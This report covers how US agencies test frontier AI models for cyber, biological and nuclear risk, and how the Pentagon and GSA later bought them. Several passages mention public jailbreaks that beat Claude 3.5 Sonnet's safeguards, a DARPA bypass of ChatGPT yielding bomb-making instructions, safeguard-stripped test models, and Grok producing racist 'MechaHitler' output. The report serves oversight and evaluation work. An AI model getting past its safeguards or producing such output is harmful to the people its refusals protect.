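# AI safety testing partnerships and later US defense and federal contracts

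## How the US government tests AI models and how it buys them

Since 2024 the US government has both tested and bought the most capable general-purpose AI models. Government evaluators test whether the models could help someone break into a computer network or build a weapon. Other officials buy them for soldiers, analysts and office staff to use at work. Both groups deal with much the same few developers, known as frontier AI companies, such as Anthropic (which makes Claude), OpenAI (ChatGPT), Google (Gemini) and xAI (Grok). Judging whether one activity led to the other requires knowing how each works, who runs it and what records it leaves.

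### Testing

The main testing body is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement laboratory. It opened as the US AI Safety Institute and became CAISI in June 2025. On September 29, 2026, President Trump signed an order to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" (The White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026), and CAISI then became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. This report uses the name CAISI because it appears on the 2026 testing agreements.

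According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, CAISI's job is to make voluntary agreements with developers and to lead unclassified evaluations of abilities that may threaten national security, with a focus on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It is not a regulator. A testing agreement is a memorandum under which a company gives the evaluators access to its models before and after release. Anthropic and OpenAI signed the first two in August 2024, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed in May 2026. CAISI doesn't need an agreement to test a model that anyone can download, and in 2026 it assessed one such model, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai.

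To evaluate a model, evaluators pick a harm that worries them and break it into tasks that a real attacker would have to complete. They then give the model the tasks and any software tools it needs, and score how far it gets. The UK AI Security Institute, CAISI's British counterpart, tested Anthropic's Mythos model on a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. Mythos could complete the attack with some reliability. According to Ball and Frazier (2026), in *Kicking the Tires*, the same attack would take 20 hours of human work. Biological and chemical weapons are harder to test for because nobody can run a real attack. Evaluators instead use substitutes, such as questions about laboratory work that normally only a specialist can answer. A model may do well on these and still be of little use to someone with no laboratory skill.

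Commercial models refuse many dangerous requests, so evaluators can learn little from those refusals about what a model could do if someone bypassed its safeguards. Developers therefore frequently give CAISI versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, according to NIST's May 2026 announcement, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Specialists from other agencies can take part through the TRAINS Taskforce, an interagency group that CAISI convenes, and the agreements allow for work in classified settings.

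A second testing channel opened in June 2026, when Executive Order 14409 required several agencies to build a classified process for measuring the cyber abilities of AI models (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to qualify as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order states explicitly that it does not create any mandatory license. The White House finished the detailed framework in August, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The White House had still not published it by October 13, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, listed what outsiders could not tell about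 it, including which models it covers.

No law requires companies to give the government unreleased models with their safeguards removed, but doing so has one modest benefit, which is advice. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the 2024 agreements came with a plan to give the companies feedback on possible safety improvements. Ball and Frazier suggest two defensive motives, though they are arguing about what should appeal to companies rather than reporting what companies have said. They argue that a company that skips testing will be blamed if its model is then used in a wave of cyberattacks, and that a working voluntary system is the best protection against a compulsory one. They also doubt that the president could compel companies to provide access to their models. The likeliest legal basis is the Defense Production Act of 1950,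 which lets the government direct industry for national defense, but they think none of its powers fits this use well.

*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Adam Conner's article for the Center for American Progress, concludes that the program is voluntary in name only. The think tank opposes much of the administration's agenda. On June 12, 2026, ten days after the executive order, the Commerce Department put export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which ended public access to them. Two weeks later, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners and said it did so at the government's request. The dates support Conner's account of summer 2026, though he is inferring that OpenAI feared similar treatment. The export controls can't explain the memoranda of August 2024 or May 2026, which came earlier.

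Neither Ball and Frazier nor Conner gives the hope of government sales as a reason for cooperating.

### Buying

Most federal purchasing follows the Federal Acquisition Regulation, which covers nearly every step. For an ordinary competed contract, the agency publishes a solicitation describing what it needs and how it will judge offers. Officials score companies' proposals against the published factors, choose a winner and record their reasons. A losing bidder may protest the decision before the Government Accountability Office or a court. The process is slow, and it leaves a written record. If an agency gave a company credit for letting CAISI test its models, that credit should appear in the published factors or the recorded reasons.

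The Pentagon made its best-known AI deals through other transaction agreements. These are contracts, often for prototypes, that are exempt from most federal procurement rules. The two sides can negotiate terms such as intellectual property and accounting from scratch, which suits technology companies that want to avoid federal paperwork. In 2025, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) used these agreements for awards of up to $200 million each to four frontier AI companies. If the original award was competitive, a successful prototype can lead to a follow-on award without a new competition.

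(CDAO has a new name as well. On November 13, 2026 it became the Super Intelligence Office, as Newsroom America's *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026) reported from the Pentagon's release. The Pentagon itself has gone by "Department of War" since September 2025, though only Congress can formally change the name, as Vincent (2026), in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, points out. Existing programs and solicitations continue under the new banner.)

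That flexibility comes with a limited public record. Poulson reports in *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed* that other transaction agreements do not appear on USASpending.gov, the government's spending website, because the acquisition rulebook does not cover them. He also reports that in late February 2026 the administration began redirecting the main public database of military AI contracts to a site that requires a login to view such records.

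Poulson's newsletter also shows how misleading a contract's headline value can be. A contract ceiling is the most the government may spend under the contract, so a company with a high ceiling may have earned very little. An obligation is money the government has legally committed, and payment comes later. OpenAI's CDAO award had a ceiling of $200 million, which press coverage mostly treated as its value. Poulson found that the office had obligated about $2 million, one percent of the ceiling. A $3.5 million contract to train US Cyber Command staff to use AI had brought the company more, and almost nobody had noticed it. His figures date from around March 2026, and the obligations may have grown since.

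Civilian agencies mostly buy through the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates purchasing terms for the whole federal government. Its main instrument is the Multiple Award Schedule, a standing catalog of sellers that GSA has vetted and whose terms and maximum prices it has already agreed on. Agencies can order from the catalog without negotiating a new contract from scratch, and a listed company earns revenue only when an agency places an order. Since 2025 GSA has also negotiated government-wide discounts directly with technology makers through a program called OneGov. As of November 25, 2026, GSA's *Buy SI* lists offers from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, xAI and the search company Perplexity, whose product costs 25 cents per agency. At that price, any benefit to the seller comes from users getting accustomed to the product rather than from the revenue.

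A cloud service must also have, or be seeking, authorization from FedRAMP, the federal program that checks whether such services are secure enough for agencies to use.

### Two sets of offices

CAISI, which tests models, is in the Commerce Department, and the large buyers are CDAO in the Pentagon and GSA, an independent agency. CAISI examines what malicious users could do with a model, while a purchasing office needs to know whether the model will do a job for the agency's own staff, at what price and on what legal terms. GSA encourages agencies to test before they buy and runs a platform, USAi, where they can try out and compare models, but agencies use that testing to judge how useful a model is.

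An evaluator treats a model's ability to find and exploit software flaws as a hazard, but the same ability can give an office that defends networks a reason to buy the model. Executive Order 14409 reflects both views. It directs the NSA to identify models with advanced cyber abilities and the Department of Homeland Security to help agencies get access to those models for defense, where appropriate.

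That order also blurs the line between the testing and buying offices, because the NSA, which now decides which models need the closest look, is part of the Pentagon, the largest buyer. Smaller links already existed. CAISI coordinates with the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies on evaluation methods, and TRAINS exposes officials from across government to the results. In November 2026 an Associated Press story, PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), revealed that CAISI officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about their independence. A test result or a company's reputation for being cooperative could reach purchasing officials through any of these channels, but showing that this happened would require separate evidence.

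### Three claims and what would test them

Three claims about testing and contracts are easy to run together, and each needs its own evidence.

The claim that testing came before contracts holds only if every company signed a testing agreement before its first relevant contract. Announcement dates may not settle this, because companies can share models informally before announcing an agreement or without ever announcing one. The answer also depends on what counts as a company's first sale. Poulson reports that Anthropic was working with the Central Intelligence Agency by late 2023, months before it signed its testing agreement. If that work was a paid contract, the claim is false for that agency.

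Even if testing always came before the contracts, that would not establish that it helped cause them. Evaluators have a reason to test one of the best models in the world, and agencies have a reason to buy it, so testing and contracts would go together even if the officials involved never spoke. A company might also accept tests to protect business it already has or hopes to win. Better evidence would be a solicitation that gives credit for testing, a purchasing official who cites a CAISI result, or an agency that chooses a tested company over a comparable untested one. The claim would be weaker if untested companies won the same awards on the same terms, or if a company in good standing with the testers lost its contracts anyway. If the record of a competed contract doesn't mention testing, that would be evidence against testing having played any role, because the selection factors are published.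 The same omission means much less for an other transaction agreement, because so little of the reasoning becomes public.

**The combination locks out rivals.** This claim could mean that new sellers can't enter the market or that buyers can't easily switch suppliers. Stan (2026) makes the first argument in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, writing that the companies that have read the unpublished White House framework are the big ones, while developers of open-source models were largely absent from the preview. That would put those developers at a disadvantage if agencies began to require compliance with the framework. The second problem, lock-in, occurs when changing suppliers costs a buyer so much that it stays even when a rival offers more. Repeated follow-on awards without competition would be evidence of lock-in, as would high measured costs of moving to another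 model. A buyer that replaced its supplier quickly and cheaply would be strong evidence against it. New sellers on GSA's list would weaken the case that outsiders can't get in, and Perplexity is on that list even though it appears in neither of NIST's announcements of testing agreements. A short list of winners proves little by itself, since few companies can build a frontier model. A large contract ceiling doesn't show that a buyer has become dependent on a supplier either, since the money committed may be only one percent of the ceiling.

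## The first testing agreements, 2023 to mid-2025

Voluntary testing grew out of promises that AI companies made to the White House in July 2023. Anthropic and OpenAI signed the first testing agreements in August 2024, and by then both had taken steps toward defense or intelligence customers. The order of events therefore can't show that testing led to government business, at least for these two companies.

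### From promises to agreements

On July 21, 2023, President Biden convened seven companies at the White House: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. According to the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), they committed to test their systems before release, partly through independent experts, and to share information about risks with governments and with one another. The full text, in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), lists what testers should look for, including whether a model makes it easier to build biological, chemical or radiological weapons, helps someone find and exploit software flaws, or can copy itself. The commitments on particular models covered only those more powerful overall than GPT-4, Claude 2 and every other model then on the market. The companies intended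 to keep their commitments until regulations on much the same issues took effect.

None of them promised to give the government access to a model. A company could meet the testing pledge, which had no legal force, with its own staff and outside experts it chose. Sixteen companies had signed by November 2024, including the defense software company Palantir, according to FedScoop's *Where Biden’s voluntary AI commitments go from here*. xAI was not publicly among them, and it's unclear whether the White House ever asked it to join.

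The US AI Safety Institute, which later became CAISI, formally opened in February 2024. The UK AI Safety Institute (since renamed the AI Security Institute) ran the first known government test of an unreleased Claude model. FedScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic enter AI agreements with US AI Safety Institute* reports that the UK institute tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its June 2024 release and shared the results with the US institute. The US institute did not yet have an agreement with Anthropic.

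NIST announced the agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI on August 29, 2024. They gave the institute access to each company's "major new models". In return, the companies would get feedback from the American and British institutes and take part in joint research on how to measure and reduce risks. In its announcement, NIST didn't define "major" or mention any payment or advantage in government purchasing. *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) describes the agreements as non-binding memoranda, so a company could presumably have withheld a model without legal penalty.

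Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote on X that it was "important that this happens at the national level". California's legislature had passed an AI safety bill with penalties that same week, and OpenAI, Google and Meta had all written to lawmakers with concerns about it. Jackson reads Altman's remark as a dig at the bill. If that's right, OpenAI had a reason unrelated to government sales to cooperate with federal testers, since a working voluntary program strengthened the case against state rules. Jack Clark, Anthropic's head of policy, said his company's reason was that rigorous testing would help it find and reduce risks before a model reached many users.

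Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon had no such agreement. They belonged to the AI Safety Institute Consortium, a wider group that supported the institute's work. Google DeepMind and Microsoft did not sign agreements until 2026.

Meta's downloadable Llama 3.1 405B was an early test subject even without a memorandum. In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes ran it on three standard benchmarks, including one that measures performance in fourteen languages. NIST describes the exercise as practice in joint testing, with no aim of producing new results about the model.

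### What the early tests found

The American and British institutes published two joint evaluations of AI models in late 2024. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* covered a model that Anthropic released on October 22. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* covered one that OpenAI released on December 5. The institutes tested each model and gave the developer their findings before its release.

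The testers used multiple-choice questions, expert review and practical tasks with software tools. The US institute tested hacking skills with 40 publicly available cybersecurity challenges. The upgraded Sonnet solved 13 of them, one fewer than the best comparison model. The later o1 solved 18, including three cryptography challenges that no comparison model had solved.

In biology, Sonnet's answers to research questions were about as good as those of other models and mostly well below those of human experts. When the testers gave it bioinformatics software, it sometimes beat the experts. The testers also tried jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model answer requests it should refuse. Jailbreaks that were already public got past Sonnet's safeguards in most cases. NIST noted that earlier research had found the same weakness in other AI systems.

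Of these results, the software engineering scores come closest to what a purchasing office would want when choosing a supplier. Sonnet completed 66% of the British institute's tasks, and in the later exercise o1 completed 50%, compared with 67% for the best comparison model. But o1 had trouble using tools, and the testers said that a better-adapted version might do better on many tests.

The scores also changed between the two exercises. In November, the highest score the British institute published on its "apprentice" level hacking tasks was Sonnet's 36%. In December, one comparison model scored 46% at that level, although all four comparison models had been part of the November exercise. The institute may have changed its setup or run a different selection of models each time. Either way, small gaps between companies in these reports mean little. NIST called the findings preliminary and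 said the comparisons were only meant to help interpret the results.

### The nuclear work

In April 2024, four months before its agreement with the AI Safety Institute, Anthropic began a testing partnership with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that maintains the US nuclear stockpile. NNSA specialists "red-teamed" Claude, or tried to make it fail, to see whether it could help someone develop a nuclear weapon. They started with Claude 3 Sonnet and went on to Claude 3.5 Sonnet in a pilot that ran until February 2025.

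A private company can't easily do this kind of testing alone, because much of the knowledge needed to recognize a dangerous answer is secret. According to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024), Anthropic used its existing partnership with Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business, to prepare Claude for government use. Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model in a top secret environment. The company didn't disclose what the specialists found.

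After a year of red-teaming, NNSA and Anthropic developed a classifier, an AI system that sorts conversations into categories. NNSA listed signs that distinguish a worrying conversation about weapons from a harmless one about nuclear energy, medicine or policy, and Anthropic built the classifier from that list. To test it without exposing secrets or users' data, Anthropic took example prompts from NNSA and generated hundreds of artificial ones. It ran them through the classifier, sent NNSA the results and refined the classifier in response to the agency's comments.

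Anthropic reported that in preliminary tests the classifier caught 94.8% of the weapons queries and wrongly flagged none of the harmless ones, for an overall accuracy of 96.2%. Those figures imply that roughly three quarters of the test prompts were dangerous. In real traffic, few conversations concern nuclear matters, and a filter that raises no false alarms on a few dozen or a few hundred harmless prompts can still raise some among millions. When Anthropic ran the classifier on a share of actual conversations, it wrongly flagged some discussions of news from the Middle East. A second step, which reviews several flagged conversations together, identified those as harmless. The classifier also caught test prompts from Anthropic's own red team, whose members didn't know it was running.

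### What a company could gain

The clearest benefit was technical. Both companies learned about their models' abilities before release, and Anthropic also got a list of nuclear warning signs that it could hardly have written alone. These gains are well documented, though the account of the nuclear classifier comes from Anthropic.

Specialists from outside the Commerce Department also helped the US institute test o1. Those from the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency helped with the hacking tests, and those from the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security helped with biology. So some people in agencies that might later buy OpenAI's products had helped evaluate one. NIST doesn't say whether they met anyone from OpenAI. It would also be a guess to say that they told colleagues who buy software what they had learned.

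Anthropic mentioned testing when it addressed government customers in June 2024. *Expanding access to Claude for government* announced that agencies could get Claude through Amazon's government marketplaces, and it also described the British test of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the sharing of its results with the US institute. This shows that Anthropic thought its testing record was worth mentioning to agencies, but not that the record mattered to any of them.

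The evidence on security clearances is weaker still. To support classified projects directly, a company needs a facility clearance as well as cleared staff. The Pentagon's Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. Neither side disputed this fact, which comes from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) in Anthropic's later lawsuit against the Pentagon. The court's account of the clearance doesn't mention safety testing.

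The nuclear work took place in a top secret setting, but that alone doesn't show that it helped. NNSA's own staff did the red-teaming, and the agency wrote its list of warning signs at a classification level that let it share them with Anthropic's team. At least that part of the project seems designed to spare Anthropic's staff from handling the most sensitive material. Whether any of these gains later led to a contract is harder to establish.

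### The first steps toward military customers

OpenAI changed its rules on military use seven months before it signed its testing agreement. Until January 10, 2024, its usage policies banned "weapons development" and "military and warfare". The new version still barred users from developing weapons or harming people, but it dropped the general ban on military use. The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for "Military and Warfare"* (2024) brought the change to public attention.

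OpenAI first said it wanted clearer rules that were easier to apply. Its spokesperson then said the company also wanted to pursue some national security uses, such as cybersecurity tools with the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's research agency. The Washington Times (2024) reported that OpenAI had rewritten the rules so that its Defense Department work could go ahead.

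Heidy Khlaaf, an AI safety engineer who had written with OpenAI researchers about the risks of military use, told The Intercept that the new policy put legality ahead of safety, since developing weapons is often lawful. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist who studies military AI, thought OpenAI could support military operations under the policy as long as the company stayed away from weapons themselves.

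DARPA had already done some testing of its own. In 2023, the Washington Times reported that a DARPA program had bypassed ChatGPT's safeguards and obtained bomb-making instructions. At least one part of the Pentagon could therefore study OpenAI's product and its faults before the AI Safety Institute existed.

Anthropic approached intelligence agencies first. In June 2024, it announced that Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3 Sonnet were available on Amazon's marketplace for US intelligence agencies and on GovCloud, Amazon's service for government work. It also wrote exceptions to its usage policy that let selected agencies use Claude to analyze foreign intelligence where the law allowed it, such as to uncover human trafficking or a covert influence campaign, or to warn of possible military action. The agencies still could not use Claude to design weapons, spread disinformation or carry out malicious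 cyber operations.

Anthropic next moved Claude onto classified systems in November 2024, when Palantir announced that it would offer Claude to defense and intelligence agencies inside its own software, hosted by Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic. Palantir's system was accredited at Impact Level 6, a Pentagon security grade for cloud systems that hold information up to "secret", one step below top secret. Few companies had this accreditation. Axios' *Anthropic, Palantir, Amazon team up on defense AI* (2024) explained that contractors need accreditation to sell software for high-security work, and that Palantir had long served government and defense customers.

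Selling through partners is a simpler explanation for Anthropic's early lead in classified work than its testing record. Partners that already had secure systems and government customers could provide Claude to those customers, whether or not the customers knew of the AI Safety Institute. The NNSA pilot and the Palantir deal both relied on Amazon, so the same business relationship may have made both the testing and the sales possible.

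Meta had also recently opened its Llama models to defense partners, according to Maginative's *Anthropic, Palantir, and AWS Partner to Bring Claude AI Models*. It had no announced testing agreement. Scale AI, which supplies data for training AI, had built a defense model on top of Llama. OpenAI had deals with several civilian agencies, including the Treasury and NASA, according to Axios's story on the nuclear testing. Meta's case suggests that companies didn't need a testing agreement to enter the defense market in 2024, at least if they offered models that others could download and run themselves.

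In early 2025 Anthropic put Thiyagu Ramasamy in charge of its public sector business, according to Nextgov's *Anthropic introduces new Claude Gov models with national security focus* (2025). That March, the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers, through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. Anthropic announced the models publicly in June, in *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers* (2025), when agencies were already using them. It had built them using feedback from its national security customers, and, among other differences, they refused less often when working with classified material.

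Anthropic said that Claude Gov had received the same safety testing as its other models, but it didn't mention any test by the AI Safety Institute. Anthropic's terms for Pentagon users still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, two limits that caused a serious dispute in 2026.

### The institute's new name

On June 3, 2025, three days before the Claude Gov announcement, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He said people had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation for too long. Under the Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), the center would stay at NIST and keep its voluntary agreements. It would also assess foreign adversaries' AI systems, look for hidden backdoors in them, and oppose "burdensome and unnecessary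 regulation" of American technology abroad.

Observers disagreed about how much had changed. Chris MacKenzie of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation said in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* that the institute's core mission was continuing under a new name. In an opinion article a month later, Carvao (2025) saw a shift from long-term risk and public accountability toward speed and global competition.

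MacKenzie has the better case about the testing itself. The evaluations of Sonnet and o1 had already concentrated on hacking, biology and software development. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce, President Biden's October 2024 National Security Memorandum had made the institute the center of the government's testing of advanced models. But Carvao is right about the stated purpose. The 2023 commitments had covered bias and discrimination as well as weapons, while Lutnick told the center in his statement to focus on "demonstrable risks" to national security.

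The statement also made the center the main government contact for industry on testing and joint research involving commercial AI. Companies that cooperated with the center now had an official channel to a body that worked with the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies, some of their largest potential customers. But Lutnick gave the center no role in those agencies' purchasing decisions.

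## The Pentagon's four frontier AI contracts of 2025

On June 16, 2025, thirteen days after Lutnick renamed the testing center, the Pentagon announced an agreement with OpenAI worth up to $200 million. On July 14 it announced three more, with Anthropic, Google and xAI, each with the same ceiling. CDAO, the Pentagon's AI office, made all four awards. These deals are a good place to look for evidence of whether safety work helped companies win government business, because one office chose four frontier AI companies for the same job within a month and part of the paperwork is now public.

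The contracts were for building prototypes. In its July announcement, CDAO (2025) said it wanted "agentic AI workflows", in which a model carries out a series of steps instead of only answering a question. For example, a chatbot can draft a request for spare parts, but an agent could also check the stock and file the request. CDAO was already giving many headquarters staff commercial models through an Army platform, so it didn't need these contracts for basic chatbot access. The prototypes could serve either office work or "warfighting". An OpenAI official said in Breaking Defense's *‘OpenAI For Government’ launches with $200M win from Pentagon CDAO* (2025) that every use had to follow the company's policies, which banned using its tools to develop or use weapons.

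### The contract form and the money

The four awards were prototype other transaction agreements. The Department of Defense's *Contracts For Jun. 16, 2025* (2025) lists OpenAI's award as a "fixed amount, prototype, other transaction agreement", and its *Contracts For Jul. 14, 2025* (2025) uses the same words for the other three. Anthropic also announced its award as a two-year prototype other transaction agreement. Press accounts differed on the contract type, and DefenseScoop's *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead* mistakenly called the awards indefinite-delivery, indefinite-quantity contracts, an ordinary federal form under which an agency places orders as it needs them.

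In DefenseScoop's *Pentagon tapping OpenAI, other vendors for ‘frontier AI’ projects*, an OpenAI spokesperson said the project's structure also allowed the prototype work to lead to a follow-on production agreement, which might not need a new competition.

xAI's name doesn't appear in the July notice. The third recipient is AIQ Phase LLC of San Francisco. CDAO named Anthropic, Google and xAI as its new partners the same day, so AIQ Phase is almost certainly the legal entity through which xAI signed.

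The Pentagon initially obligated $1,999,998 to each company, or just under $8 million of the contracts' combined $800 million ceiling. OpenAI was then reporting about $10 billion a year in recurring revenue, so its full $200 million would have equaled 2% of that revenue and the initial obligation equaled 0.02%.

HigherGov's *HQ08832590012*, an entry in a public database of federal contracts, gives the total obligation on OpenAI's contract as $1,999,999 at the end of March 2026, one dollar more than at the start nine months earlier. The end date was by then June 2027, a year later than originally set. HigherGov's August 2025 entries for Anthropic (*HQ08832590014*), Google (*HQ08832590013*) and AIQ Phase (*HQ08832590015*) also show two-year terms and obligations of about $2 million.

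On the public record, OpenAI's award was much like other big Pentagon technology contracts, which often have a huge headline value but guarantee only a small part of it. In June 2025, Breaking Defense had seen a "stark contrast" between them. The outlet was more careful in July. *Anthropic, Google and xAI win $200M each from Pentagon AI chief* pointed out that the $800 million total assumed CDAO would use every option in all four contracts, which it didn't have to do.

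OpenAI may still have earned more than $2 million from this work. The company and the Pentagon expanded the agreement in February 2026, and money for the added work could be in records the public can't see.

### How CDAO chose the companies

HigherGov lists all four awards as "competed" through a program solicitation, a published call for proposals, and gives the number of bidders as "not applicable". The awards were therefore competed at least formally, but these entries don't show how many companies took part or why these four won.

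CDAO probably made the four awards through a call that it opened on May 1, 2025. According to CDAO's *Frontier AI Strategic Focus Area*, companies could apply by submitting a five-minute video pitch through Tradewinds, the office's online marketplace for AI proposals. The office planned to review pitches and make awards on a rolling basis, and expected to spend about $50 million across several contracts in the 2025 fiscal year. The call's subject and dates fit the four awards. The $8 million that the Pentagon obligated fits the budget, although the contracts' combined ceiling of $800 million far exceeds it. CDAO's July announcement doesn't mention the call, so the connection is an inference.

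If this was the call, it indicates what CDAO valued. It defines a frontier model by its performance on public benchmarks and similar assessments. CDAO reserved the right to prefer companies whose products already ran on government networks or had equivalent security approval, and it warned that some projects might require a facility clearance. Both conditions suited Anthropic, because Palantir was already offering Claude on classified systems. The call doesn't mention the AI Safety Institute or offer credit for letting the government test a model. The omission isn't conclusive, because the call refers applicants to a separate announcement for the rules of assessment. Still, if CDAO had wanted to reward testing, it would have had an obvious place to say so, next to the preference for products already in use.

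One of the four areas of interest in CDAO's call covered safety products such as guardrails, monitoring software and frameworks for assessing risk. A company could pitch these whether or not any government body had tested its models.

In public, CDAO explained the awards mostly in terms of technology and talent. An official told DefenseScoop in June that access to "top tier talent" was critical for building agents that would increase the military's "lethality" and efficiency. In the July announcement's one sentence about safety, CDAO credited frontier AI companies as a group with pioneering work on the "benefits and risks" of the technology, but it gave no examples of what any one company had done.

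Katrina Mulligan, OpenAI's head of national security policy and partnerships, told DefenseScoop that the $200 million ceiling "reflects the Department's trust in OpenAI" to bring frontier AI into critical settings responsibly. Four weeks later, three competitors had the same ceiling, so the figure can't be a sign of special trust in OpenAI.

### How xAI came to be included

xAI was the most contested choice. About a week before its award, the company released an update to its Grok chatbot, which then made racist comments and called itself "MechaHitler", as Mathews (2025), in *Elon Musk spent months slashing federal contracts*, reported. Elon Musk, xAI's chief executive, had also spent much of that year inside the government, cutting other companies' federal contracts through the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE).

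A former Pentagon contracting official said that the xAI contract "came out of nowhere" after the Pentagon had been considering other companies for months. Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, repeated the remark in a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, according to her office's *Warren Questions Pentagon Awarding $200 Million Contract to Integrate Elon Musk’s “Grok* (2025). *The MechaHitler defense contract is raising red flags*, an article about the letter, adds that the Pentagon had not considered xAI for such a contract before March 2025, according to reports Warren cited.

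If this account is right and CDAO had been considering the other companies for months before it added xAI, it was probably doing so before the May call opened. The competition may then have served partly to formalize choices that the office had nearly made.

In a letter to Hegseth on September 10, 2025, Warren asked whether officials had discussed the contract with Musk while he worked for the government, and whether it had gone through a "DOGE review". She also asked what work xAI would do, how the Pentagon would use Grok and who would answer for any failures. She gave Hegseth two weeks to reply. Asked about the letter for DefenseScoop's *Hegseth asked to defend Pentagon’s ‘uniquely troubling’ deal with Musk-owned xAI*, a Pentagon spokesperson said only that the department responds to members of Congress directly. Warren's office said she hadn't written to Hegseth about the other three companies.

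Political favoritism in xAI's award is plausible but unproven. Musk had access to sensitive contracting data while in government, and Katie Miller, the wife of a senior White House aide, was working for xAI by the time of the award. But Musk and Trump had fallen out in public that June, and Trump had threatened to cancel the government contracts of all Musk's companies. xAI also built the kind of model sought in the May call, and it received the same ceiling and initial money as its rivals. Government safety testing plays no part in either explanation, and xAI had no announced US testing agreement until May 2026.

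### The dispute over vetting

After the July awards, DefenseScoop asked CDAO what it had done beforehand to check that the four companies' models were safe enough for military use. A defense official replied that the Pentagon would assess "opportunities and risks" as part of the prototyping work, and that it was using "risk management practices" throughout. The official also promised that any deployment would comply with security policies and executive orders, but declined to add anything in response to follow-up questions. The official described checks during and after the prototype stage, but did not say whether CDAO had made any before it signed.

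Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force lieutenant general, thought the office had missed an easy chance to reassure people. He was the first head of the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, which later became part of CDAO. He thought the official should simply have said that CDAO would work closely with the companies on testing and evaluation, the military's term for formally checking that a system works and is safe. He also wanted to know whether the companies had handed over their model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. With the weights, the government could examine a model far more thoroughly than it can by prompting it. Anthropic told DefenseScoop that it doesn't share its weights.

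Heidy Khlaaf, the engineer who had criticized OpenAI's policy change on military use, was by then chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute. She went further than Shanahan, arguing that proper testing takes much longer than the pace of these awards allowed, and she doubted that the models would meet the usual standards for critical military systems. The Pentagon had also recently halved its operational testing office. She thought the Grok incident illustrated the danger, because xAI had changed the model's behavior simply by rewriting its standing instructions.

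Khlaaf accepted that some research and prototype contracts don't need this kind of testing, but she thought these did, because CDAO had said they would address critical national security problems. She thought even experiments could do harm. If the military trains a model on sensitive data, for instance, an outsider may be able to recover some of that data by studying the model's answers.

The Pentagon's position is easier to defend for a $2 million prototype than for a system that soldiers rely on. A prototype is partly a test of whether something works, and Shanahan himself was happy for the military to "play around" with the models as long as it had good grounds for confidence before using them in operations. The Pentagon had also spent almost 18 months studying generative AI through Task Force Lima, a CDAO group, before endorsing the technology, with precautions, in December 2024. But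 the task force studied the technology in general and couldn't have covered models released later.

The AI Safety Institute had tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic in late 2024 and published the results, but neither the CDAO official's statement nor Anthropic's comments to DefenseScoop mention them. Anthropic instead cited an international certificate for managing AI responsibly and public rankings of how well models resist jailbreaks and avoid false statements. These omissions are only weak evidence that the institute's results played no part in the selection, because officials and press offices often leave out relevant facts.

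In March 2026, eight months after the award to xAI, Warren (2026) wrote to Hegseth again following reports that the Pentagon would allow Grok onto classified systems. She asked whether the department had tested or evaluated Grok at all. She cited a Wall Street Journal report that a classified National Security Agency review had found security concerns particular to Grok. According to the same report, the Pentagon's chief of responsible AI had circulated memos about Grok's safety problems and had resigned partly because he thought safety had become an afterthought.

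If the Journal's report is right, part of the Pentagon examined Grok, and the department gave xAI more access despite the findings. Warren's letter has no date for the NSA review, so the review may have come before or after the July 2025 award.

### What the contract papers contain

The agreements were not public until September 2026, when a Freedom of Information Act lawsuit produced more than 400 pages of them, many heavily redacted. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* describes the documents, which cover the original deals with all four companies and some later amendments. The nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology helped The Intercept with the lawsuit.

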